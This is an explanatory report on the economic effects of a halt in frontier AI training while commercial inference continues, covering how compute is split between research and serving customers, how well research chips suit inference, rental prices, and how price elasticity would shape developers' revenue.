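# The economic effects of halting frontier AI training while commercial inference continues

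## What would a training halt stop, and what would keep running?

In a training halt, companies stop developing more capable AI models but keep selling access to the models they already have. A government could order a halt, several governments could agree on one by treaty, or the developers could decide on one together. Nobody has yet tried a binding halt, but single companies have delayed their own training for short periods. OpenAI did so in September 2026, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would not begin the main training run of its next model before January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). A longer halt across more companies would raise an economic question that these delays barely raise, because training and running models use much the same equipment, but only running them brings in money from customers.

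### From experiment to paid use

Developing a model begins with a long series of experiments. Researchers test changes to the design, the data or the training method on small models, and many of the changes fail. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic, June 2026) describes most progress in the field as incremental: developers make something bigger, find out what breaks, fix it and repeat the process.

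The large runs come next. Pre-training uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts a vast body of text and other data well. Further training on worked examples and tasks with checkable answers teaches the model to follow instructions, write software and use tools. Developers often use existing models to generate data for this stage. After training, they test the new model, add safeguards and release it.

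After training a model, a company runs it to answer requests or carry out tasks, which is called inference. Each request uses compute (chips, data centres and electricity), and customers pay through subscriptions or by the amount of text the model handles. The company earns nothing from training until the model goes on sale.

A training halt would stop all capability research, which is the work that makes models more capable, including training runs, experiments, data generation and failed attempts. The most visible part of this research is frontier training, the training of models more capable than any that exist. External inference, which a company sells or gives to outside users, would continue.

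The word "external" matters because developers use their own models heavily. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. With every release, Anthropic also tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Such work runs on chips in the same way as any other inference, but a halt would have to stop it because its purpose is to build a better next model. An outside business that used Claude to speed up its accounting software would be unaffected.

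Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google among them), and from neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. The cloud companies build or lease data centres and fill them with chips from Nvidia and a few other designers. Google does nearly all of these things itself. Customers pay the developers, who pay the cloud companies, who pay the chipmakers. But the cloud companies order chips and buildings long before the customers' payments arrive, and they have counted on both training and inference to use that capacity.

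A halt would therefore release the compute that capability research had been using. Companies could redeploy it to inference, safety research or other permitted work. Someone would still owe rent or loan payments on any compute left idle.

### Halt, slowdown, building ban, shutdown

People use "pause", "slowdown" and "moratorium" loosely in public debate, and they use "pacing", the most popular term since the summer of 2026, even more loosely. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call "pacing" vague and point out that it could cover many policies. The economic effects depend heavily on which of the following policies a government means.

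| Measure | Today's services | Future building |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Companies go on selling existing models and have more compute to run them on. | No developer builds a more capable model until the halt ends; data centres for inference may still go up. |
| Slowdown | Services continue, and better models still arrive, but later. | Developers keep training under limits on compute, tools or timing; construction continues. |
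| Ban on new data centres | Services continue on existing sites, where capacity grows scarce if demand keeps rising. | Developers may train anything that fits on the chips in place; new sites stop. |
| Shutdown | Customers lose access to the models. | Training stops too, and AI data centres lose most of their purpose. |

A halt allows only slightly less capability research than a steep slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes a halt as a rule that developers spend 100% of their compute on external inference and leave idle whatever they cannot use that way. Its example of a slowdown requires 70% for external inference and 25% for safety research with published results, which leaves 5% for capability research.

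Even the 100% rule has gaps. AI Futures Project expects that companies might generate training data in advance for later use, and that human engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Cheaper ways to run models would benefit customers but weaken the rule as a safety measure. Taken literally, the rule would also bar safety research that needs compute. The group would like to allow such research, but most projects mix safety with capability, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. A training halt as defined here allows safety research.

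Other slowdowns are far milder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to Lotz, the company adopted an experimental 14-day wait in November between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for capability research. Fist and colleagues would move compute and staff away from the riskiest automated research only once it crossed a danger threshold, and they accept that AI might still improve much faster under their scheme than it does today. Investors therefore need to know whether a "slowdown" means a 14-day delay or a cut to 5%.

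Unlike a training halt, a ban on new data centres would restrict future inference as well as future training, and it would not stop developers from training stronger models on the chips they already have. Fist and colleagues mention such broad bans as an example of the badly reasoned policy that a political backlash against AI could produce.

There has been one small shutdown, in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). Customers lost a service they were already using, whereas a training halt would leave existing services running. We can therefore learn little from the episode about the cost of a halt, though people may well remember it when they hear of one.

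### How the idea reached mainstream policy

People who want at least the option of a halt worry most about AI that does AI research. If models take over most of the work of building their successors, capabilities could grow faster than anyone can test, understand or control them. Fist and colleagues list the dangers as cyber or biological attacks that advance faster than the defences against them, loss of control over the AI systems, and a concentration of power in whichever company has the strongest unreleased model. They consider these risks plausible but hard to evaluate on existing evidence. A halt would keep capabilities roughly constant while researchers worked on safeguards and governments worked on oversight.

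The best-known early proposal was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with 31,810 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It did not call for "a pause on AI development in general", and it urged developers to make existing systems safer and more accurate in the meantime. The proposal would have stopped the largest training runs but let much capability research continue. No leading developer complied. Amodei has since argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weaker ones available then.

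By June 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, had stated in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It said that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, would have to stop on the same terms, and that each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expected to join such a system if it existed.

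Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes Anthropic as calling on the world's labs to slow down or stop, which is more than Anthropic wrote. The paper is more reliable on the reception, which was cool, and on the timing. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing three days earlier, and critics suspected a commercial motive.

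The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) drew much wider support inside the industry. Its signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter's site listed 1,171 names on 29 July, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that co-founders and chief scientists now supported a cause previously associated with AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres.

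In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stressed that the letter's signatories wanted governments to prepare a mechanism and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An early tally he reproduced put the signatories at about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and at nearly 10% of Anthropic's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

Governments have not gone nearly as far. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord six AI companies signed with President Trump at the end of September is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation for the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

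The people most worried about AI also disagree about a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for slowing AI development but called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026) replied a day later, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Axios' *First look* describes an earlier proposal for such a deal by his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

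### The reference case

To make the costs easier to discuss, the rest of this report uses a reference case in which all leading developers worldwide halt training for two years, with little notice. This case is an illustration, not a forecast or anyone's official proposal, and changing any of its terms would change the costs.

The reference case assumes a two-year halt, about seventeen times the six-week minimum for Anthropic's current delay. A developer can keep its research staff and cloud contracts through a six-week halt, but over two years contracts come up for renewal and chips ordered for training arrive. Customers also forgo more capability during a longer halt. In June, Anthropic reported that the length of task a model can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, and at that rate it would double six times in two years. However, customers would also have longer to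 find uses for the released compute. Two years is not an extreme assumption, since Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

The amount of warning before a halt affects who bears the loss. With a year's notice, cloud companies could cancel or redesign projects, and developers could renegotiate their contracts. Developers could also rush to finish training runs and stockpile data, which would weaken the halt. Without notice, companies would be left with projects planned around training demand that had just disappeared. A sudden halt would probably hurt the owners of buildings and chips more than the developers who rent them, because a developer can cut its research budget quickly, while a data centre needs years of use to earn back its cost.

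If a halt covers only some countries, customers can switch to developers elsewhere. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A two-year halt in the United States alone could outlast that lead, and American companies might lose sales to foreign rivals with newer models. The lead might last longer than 6 to 12 months, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, and AI Futures Project expects a domestic halt to slow them as well. A worldwide halt would remove most of this problem, but thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups also work on AI, and Fudan University doubts that any global arrangement could reach them all.

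The effects also depend on which sizes of company the halt covers. If only the leaders stop training, smaller developers can catch up, and prices may fall. But critics quoted by Allyn (2026) in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* fear that a slowdown would entrench the largest firms just as others are trying to catch up.

Expectations about when training will restart may matter as much as the length of the halt. If companies trust that training will resume on a known date, developers have a reason to keep their research teams and cloud companies have a reason to finish their data centers. If investors suspect that officials will extend the halt, they will mark down the value of all future models on the first day, and the markdown will be larger if more of AI's value lies in models that nobody has trained yet. In a model of a pause by the finance blog Bayesian Investor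 (2026), the immediate fall in US share prices is markedly larger when most of AI's near-term value requires new frontier training than when most of it comes from using existing models.

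## How much AI computing goes into making new models?

The economic effects of a training halt depend first on how much compute it frees. Developers seldom publish how they divide their chips between research and serving customers, so outsiders have estimated the split from investor documents, press reports and, since October 2026, Anthropic's stock-market filing. Research and development seems to use about half or more of the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers for which the evidence is best.

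### OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed early figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) that year and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D made up nearly three quarters of the total. The $5 billion is partly a guess, because press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its books. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Without the doubling, R&D would still have made up 69%. The reports drew on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, so spending for the last quarter was a projection.

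OpenAI split its compute more evenly between R&D and inference in 2025 than in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), each took roughly half in 2025, while the company's total computing power quadrupled. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the even split still holds, about $25 billion of that will go to R&D, five times the 2024 amount.

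These figures leave out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests they might add around 25% to OpenAI's total. Because these chips are used only for inference, including them would lower R&D's share of the compute devoted to OpenAI's models from 50% to 40%. A halt would free the same number of chips either way, but they would be a smaller addition relative to the compute customers already use.

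Epoch AI estimated from press reports of Anthropic's own projections that the company's 2025 spending was $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference, which makes the R&D share 60%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, uses the filing instead. By Gan's reading, compute for paying customers made up at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 62% and 73%, respectively, for other uses.

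"Something else" includes research and model development, some of which is safety work, as well as Anthropic's internal use of its models and its service to free users. A training halt would not stop the free service, the safety work, or internal uses unrelated to building better models, such as help with the company's legal work. The 73% is therefore a minimum for compute not used to serve paying customers, but capability research could account for considerably less. Gan accepts that the true research share may be below 64%.

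Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allows a rough check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. If paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the expense, serving them cost at most $2.4 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. The press figures for 2025 imply 60 cents. Such a steep fall is possible in so short a time because revenue grew faster than any company adds chips. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

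Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the filing Gan quotes. Any division between customers and research is therefore less reliable, because it depends on how the accountants assigned shared costs. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6% of its research compute is even less reliable, because it is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

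Spending has kept growing since June. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of the latest increase reflects higher chip prices rather than more chips. The technology research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute.

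### Why a ban on large runs would release so little

Of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, only about $500 million went to the final training runs for all the models included, among them GPT-4.5. Public debate often treats "training" as just the one large run that produces a named model. That run is still expensive. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

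Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, tested whether OpenAI was unusual. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had just listed in Hong Kong and had to disclose their R&D compute spending. Both also publish most of their models, so the cost of their final training runs can be estimated. Denain and Wu converted the computation used to train each model into chip-hours, using an assumed chip efficiency, and multiplied by a rental price of roughly $1.50 to $3 an hour. They compared each company's spending with models released about a quarter later, since developers pay for a model's research months before they release it.

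Final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Frontier developers spend so much on experiments because they have many plausible ideas to try.

Three companies are a small sample, and MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, which is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind those models from the total. They had expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally more on final runs, since followers can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that expectation,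 but Z.ai does not.

The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Chips do less work per hour during research, because jobs fail or wait for one another, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending. Spending is the better guide to the economic effects of a halt, because a chip that stands idle between two experiments is still reserved for research, and a halt would free it along with the busy ones.

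These results, combined with each company's inference costs, show how much more computing a full halt would free up than a ban on final runs alone. The R&D shares for MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI and cover slightly different months from the final-run estimates, so the last column is approximate.

| Developer | R&D as a share of compute spending | Final runs as a share of R&D | Final runs as a share of compute spending |
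|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 9.6% | 7% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 79% | 22.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | 95% | 12.3% | 12% |

A real ban on large runs would also cover those that never led to a release, so it would affect somewhat more compute than the last column shows. It might still free no compute for serving customers. As long as smaller experiments remained legal, a developer could use the chips to run more of them, and frontier developers have plenty of ideas to test. Only a ban on all capability research would force developers to use the compute for something else or leave it idle.

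### From the developers to the world

Five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, although frontier developers started the boom in AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15%. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) together used about 20% to 30%, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%.

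The newer explorer gives figures for each developer in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The explorer counts the chips each developer uses, whoever owns them. Google, for example, owns about a quarter of the world's total but probably gives DeepMind less than half of that.

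These medians add up to about 6.1 million. The share of the world's running chips this represents depends on how long new chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%.

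Nobody has a full breakdown of the remainder. Part of it runs the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements at Meta and Google. Outside analysts thought these systems used about half of Meta's AI chips in mid-2025. Google sends about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's Gemini models. Another part goes to smaller language-model developers and to businesses that run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some also goes to image and video generation, biology and robotics. A halt at the leading developers would free none of this compute, even though some of it goes into training.

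The leaders' share has probably risen since. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected computing power to grow about fourfold during the year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and roughly threefold worldwide. If that happens and the other three developers grow at the worldwide rate, the five will end 2026 with about 44% on the one-quarter assumption. Some of the most visible deals do not affect this total because they only move chips from one frontier developer to another. One example is Anthropic's agreement to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

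All five companies are American, but the reference case covers leading developers everywhere. Adding China's leading developers would raise the share only slightly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022, and leading developers there use only part of that.

### The split behind the worked examples

The examples that follow assume that a frontier developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. These numbers are explicit assumptions from Gan, who uses them as the starting point for a model of who should give up compute for safety research. They are close to OpenAI's even division in 2025 but may understate research at Anthropic. The safety share is, if anything, high, since 6% of research compute would be only 3% or 4% of Anthropic's total.

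Under this split, a halt frees half of a developer's compute. If the developer could move all of it to serving customers, customers' share would rise from 45% to 95%, slightly more than double. At a developer that put 65% into capability research and 5% into safety, customers' share would more than triple, from 30% to 95%. A developer that devotes more of its compute to research would therefore have to find more new demand to use the freed capacity.

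Suppose frontier developers hold 45% of the world's AI compute, near the projection for the end of 2026, and use half of it for capability research. A halt would then free 22.5% of the world's AI compute. The world probably had 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, and 22.5% of that is 3.6 million, about twice OpenAI's fleet at the time.

Other plausible inputs give different answers. If the developers hold 35% of world compute and use half of it for capability research, that research takes up 17.5% of world compute. If they hold 50% and use 65% of it, the share is about 32%. A ban on only final training runs would affect about 2%, at OpenAI's 2024 ratio.

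These percentages apply to a fast-growing stock of chips. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If construction continued at that pace during a halt, and research would otherwise have kept its share, the amount of compute needing another use would more than triple within the first year.

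## Would paying customers use the computing power a halt sets free?

Most of the computing power freed by a halt could run finished models, and customers would probably use much of it in time, but it is unclear how far prices would have to fall. If demand responds strongly to lower prices, a halt could raise revenue from existing models, but if it responds weakly, developers would have to cut prices so far that they earned less despite selling more. Evidence on how demand responds to price is limited and comes mostly from a small part of the market that a halt would hardly affect.

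### Turning research chips over to customers

In its stock-market filing, Anthropic says it runs its compute as a "single, fungible pool", which suggests that chips can move easily from research to customers. But the company also warns, as Gan reports, that if its needs change, it may hold leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to them. Both statements can be true, because the pool consists of chips Anthropic runs today, while the warning matters most for hardware it has promised to pay for in later years. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts its chip contracts at about $800 billion. Companies use such filings to list whatever might go wrong, so investors can learn little from the warning about how likely a mismatch is.

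How well a chip suits inference depends on its memory as much as on its calculating speed. A model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the conversation from memory, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

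Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes, and the rack must read essentially all of them at each step whether it has a hundred users or several hundred. Operators therefore serve many users together. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, total output keeps rising until the rack has about 870 simultaneous users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, calculation becomes the bottleneck at about 130 users, and adding more slows everyone down without raising total output.

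Research clusters are mostly good enough for serving customers. Training connects tens of thousands of chips, whereas one running copy of a model needs only a few dozen, according to Epoch AI. An operator can split a training cluster into many small groups, leaving part of its expensive network unused. The power supply is already in place. Distance from customers should matter little for most requests, because a model takes seconds or minutes to write an answer and the signal crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second. Customers who must keep their data in a particular country would be harder to serve from a remote site.

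Older chips are a bigger problem, because they are less useful for serving customers than standard measures of computing power suggest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6 times. The inference figure comes from an index that, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, covers memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed. Newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in calculating speed, so a count in H100 equivalents understates their usefulness to customers and overstates that of old chips. A developer that did its research on old chips would therefore have less to offer customers after a halt than the share of its computing power used for research suggests. Developers do not publish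 which chips they use for which work.

Serving customers with the freed chips also depends on software. Long agent conversations fill up a chip's fast memory, so serving software has to move part of the stored conversation to ordinary memory or disks without losing much time, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Frontier developers already run such software for their customers, but a company that took over only their chips might not have it.

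SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic because the site suited SpaceX badly. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, so hardware that fits one company's plans poorly can evidently be worth a great deal to another. But when it signed, Anthropic wanted chips for research as well as for customers, and a halt would remove every bidder's research demand at once.

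### A shortage that may be easing

For most of 2026, customers wanted more inference than developers could supply. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could generate 20 billion output tokens per second running Kimi K2.6 with short prompts. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, a length that coding sessions easily reach, they could generate only 500 million. Epoch AI estimated potential demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold.

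Epoch AI extrapolated the demand range from the token use of staff at Meta and the token allowance of some engineers at Apple to all software engineers who use AI daily. The growth rate comes from Google's token counts and a worldwide tally by the research group Exponential View. Neither source separates large models from small ones, and prices changed over the period.

The supply estimate assumes that all of those chips serve customers, although many of them were doing research. It therefore already describes something like a training halt for the part of the world's compute that it covers. On these numbers, a halt would leave plenty of capacity for short requests but could still leave too little for long coding tasks, where the highest demand estimate is eight times the supply.

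Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If a halt released 22.5% of that capacity, the worldwide share calculated earlier, it could run roughly 7 million to 38 million more agents. For comparison, the world has about 30 million software engineers. Some of the agents would work in other fields, and many would need little supervision, but companies would still have to find tasks for them and check their work.

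Rationing is more direct evidence of unmet demand. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered them incentives to work at other times. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* discusses developers' complaints about usage limits and blocked third-party tools as possible signs of a shortage. The newsletter FutureParty reported that OpenAI dropped its video product Sora to free resources and that rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) had nearly doubled. A seller that turns customers away at its list price can sell some extra capacity without a discount.

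Since November the rental market has looked weaker. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a post on a Chinese investors' forum, relays a news report on SemiAnalysis's latest research. According to the report, SpaceX had cut its hourly rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip, and SpaceX was offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. Transaction prices had fallen 9% to 24% from their autumn peaks, depending on the chip, although rents had still been rising only a few weeks earlier.

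It is too early to call this a glut. In the week to 28 November, the B200's rental price rose 4.7% while the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Measures of rental prices also differ. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October renters were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 in one index of transactions, while the typical advertised rate was $3.53. SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut early, since most of its contracts are short and it expects a large delivery of new chips next year. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that new curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad may be freeing capacity for American companies.

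Even so, 50,000 chips were enough to make the news and bring a discount. A halt at the end of 2025 would have freed the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s, roughly 70 times as many. A halt now would add the freed chips to a market already weaker than it was in the summer.

### How strongly buyers respond to price

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Lower prices increase revenue if the elasticity is above one and reduce it if the elasticity is below one.

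The best estimate so far uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used these differences to study how price affects use, comparing each host's price with its daily use across 32,539 observations. A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models both cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity raised it to 1.11. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so the data are consistent with values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

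For a worldwide halt, even an elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high in the short run. A host that cuts its price wins customers from other hosts of the same model. If every leading developer cuts prices at once, most of those gains disappear, and the extra sales have to come from people doing more with AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the elasticity of the whole market to be substantially smaller than their estimate. Some of the response they measured may also come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses hosts partly by price, rather than from buyers.

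The estimate also covers only open-weight models. Sellers of closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, rarely change a model's price after launch. Weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models. With so few price changes to study, economists don't know the elasticity of demand for closed models, whose supply would expand in a halt.

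Two other works differ on how strongly demand responds to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, finds overall demand inelastic: businesses pay high prices for important work, while hobbyists and automated pipelines use whatever is cheap. It also finds some signs that very cheap, fast models led people to use AI for many more tasks. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42, but this comes from a simulated market in which the price suddenly halves. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions about how buyers behave, so it adds little evidence about real buyers.

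The rapid growth in AI use over the past few years reflects better models as well as lower prices, and a halt would stop the improvement in models. People who expect customers to use all the freed computing power usually cite that growth and the fall in prices. The price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But the average price that OpenRouter customers paid per token stayed roughly level over 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Demand may still respond more strongly to lower prices as a halt goes on, because companies need time to build AI into their work. Demirer and colleagues allow that the response may be much larger over several years than over a few days. An elasticity somewhat below one at the start of a halt, rising to one or more by its end, fits this evidence better than any single number.

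### Prices and revenue after a halt

The effect on price and revenue depends on the elasticity of demand. Suppose the quantity customers buy is proportional to *p*^(−*e*), where *p* is the price and *e* the elasticity. To sell *k* times as much inference, sellers must change the price by a factor of *k*^(−1/*e*). Revenue is price times quantity, so it changes by a factor of *k* × *k*^(−1/*e*), or *k*^(1−1/*e*). At an elasticity of one, the price falls just enough to keep revenue the same.

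Under the split assumed earlier, a halt raises the customers' share from 45% to 95%, so *k* for one developer is 95/45, or 2.11. For the world, a halt adds 22.5% of all AI compute to the other 77.5%, so *k* is 100/77.5, or 1.29.

| Elasticity | Price, one developer (*k* = 2.11) | Revenue, one developer | Price, world (*k* = 1.29) | Revenue, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −46% | +13% | −19% | +4% |
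| 0.8 | −61% | −17% | −27% | −6% |
| 0.6 | −71% | −39% | −35% | −16% |

Prices fall sharply in every case, while revenue may rise a little or fall a lot. The table includes an elasticity of 0.6 because the market-wide elasticity may be well below the OpenRouter estimate. A developer that used 65% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety would have a *k* of 3.17. At an elasticity of 1.2, its prices would fall 62% and its revenue would rise 21%; at 0.8, its prices would fall 76% and its revenue would fall 25%.

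Neither value of *k* quite fits the reference case. All leading developers would expand together, so the supply of frontier models as a group would rise by a factor of about 2.11, and no developer could count on taking customers from the others. The worldwide figure treats all AI compute as one market, although the chips that choose posts for Facebook barely compete with those that run Claude. Frontier models do compete with cheaper models that run on other companies' chips, so the effective *k* for the market as a whole probably lies between the two values.

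### Unmet demand, growth and idle chips

The formula assumes that customers can already buy all they want at today's prices. If developers are still rationing, a halt would be better for their revenue than the formula predicts. Suppose customers would buy 30% more at today's prices than they can now get. With a *k* of 2.11 and an elasticity of 0.8, the price would then fall 45% instead of 61%, and revenue would rise 15% instead of falling 17%. Unmet demand of 16% would be enough to keep revenue level. Only developers have the data to show whether they are still rationing on that scale after November's fall in rents.

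Continued growth in demand would also help the price recover. At Epoch AI's annual rates of tenfold growth in demand and 3.4-fold growth in capacity, a price that fell because supply suddenly rose 2.11-fold would recover in about eight months. If capacity grew 4.6-fold, as agentic inference capacity did in the past year, recovery would take nearly a year. But much of the tenfold growth in demand came from models getting better. If demand grew only fivefold a year without new models, and capacity still grew 3.4-fold, recovery would take about 23 months, nearly all of a two-year halt. If demand grew no faster than capacity, the price would not recover at all. A fall in new chip orders would shorten these times.

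Developers also do not have to sell everything they can produce. When elasticity is below one, selling less brings in more money, and a company that faced little competition would rather leave some chips idle than push its prices down by 61%. Whether it could keep prices up this way depends on how closely rival frozen models compete. In a market with several similar models, each developer has a reason to fill its idle chips at any price that covers electricity and other running costs, and the price would fall by much of the amount shown in the table.

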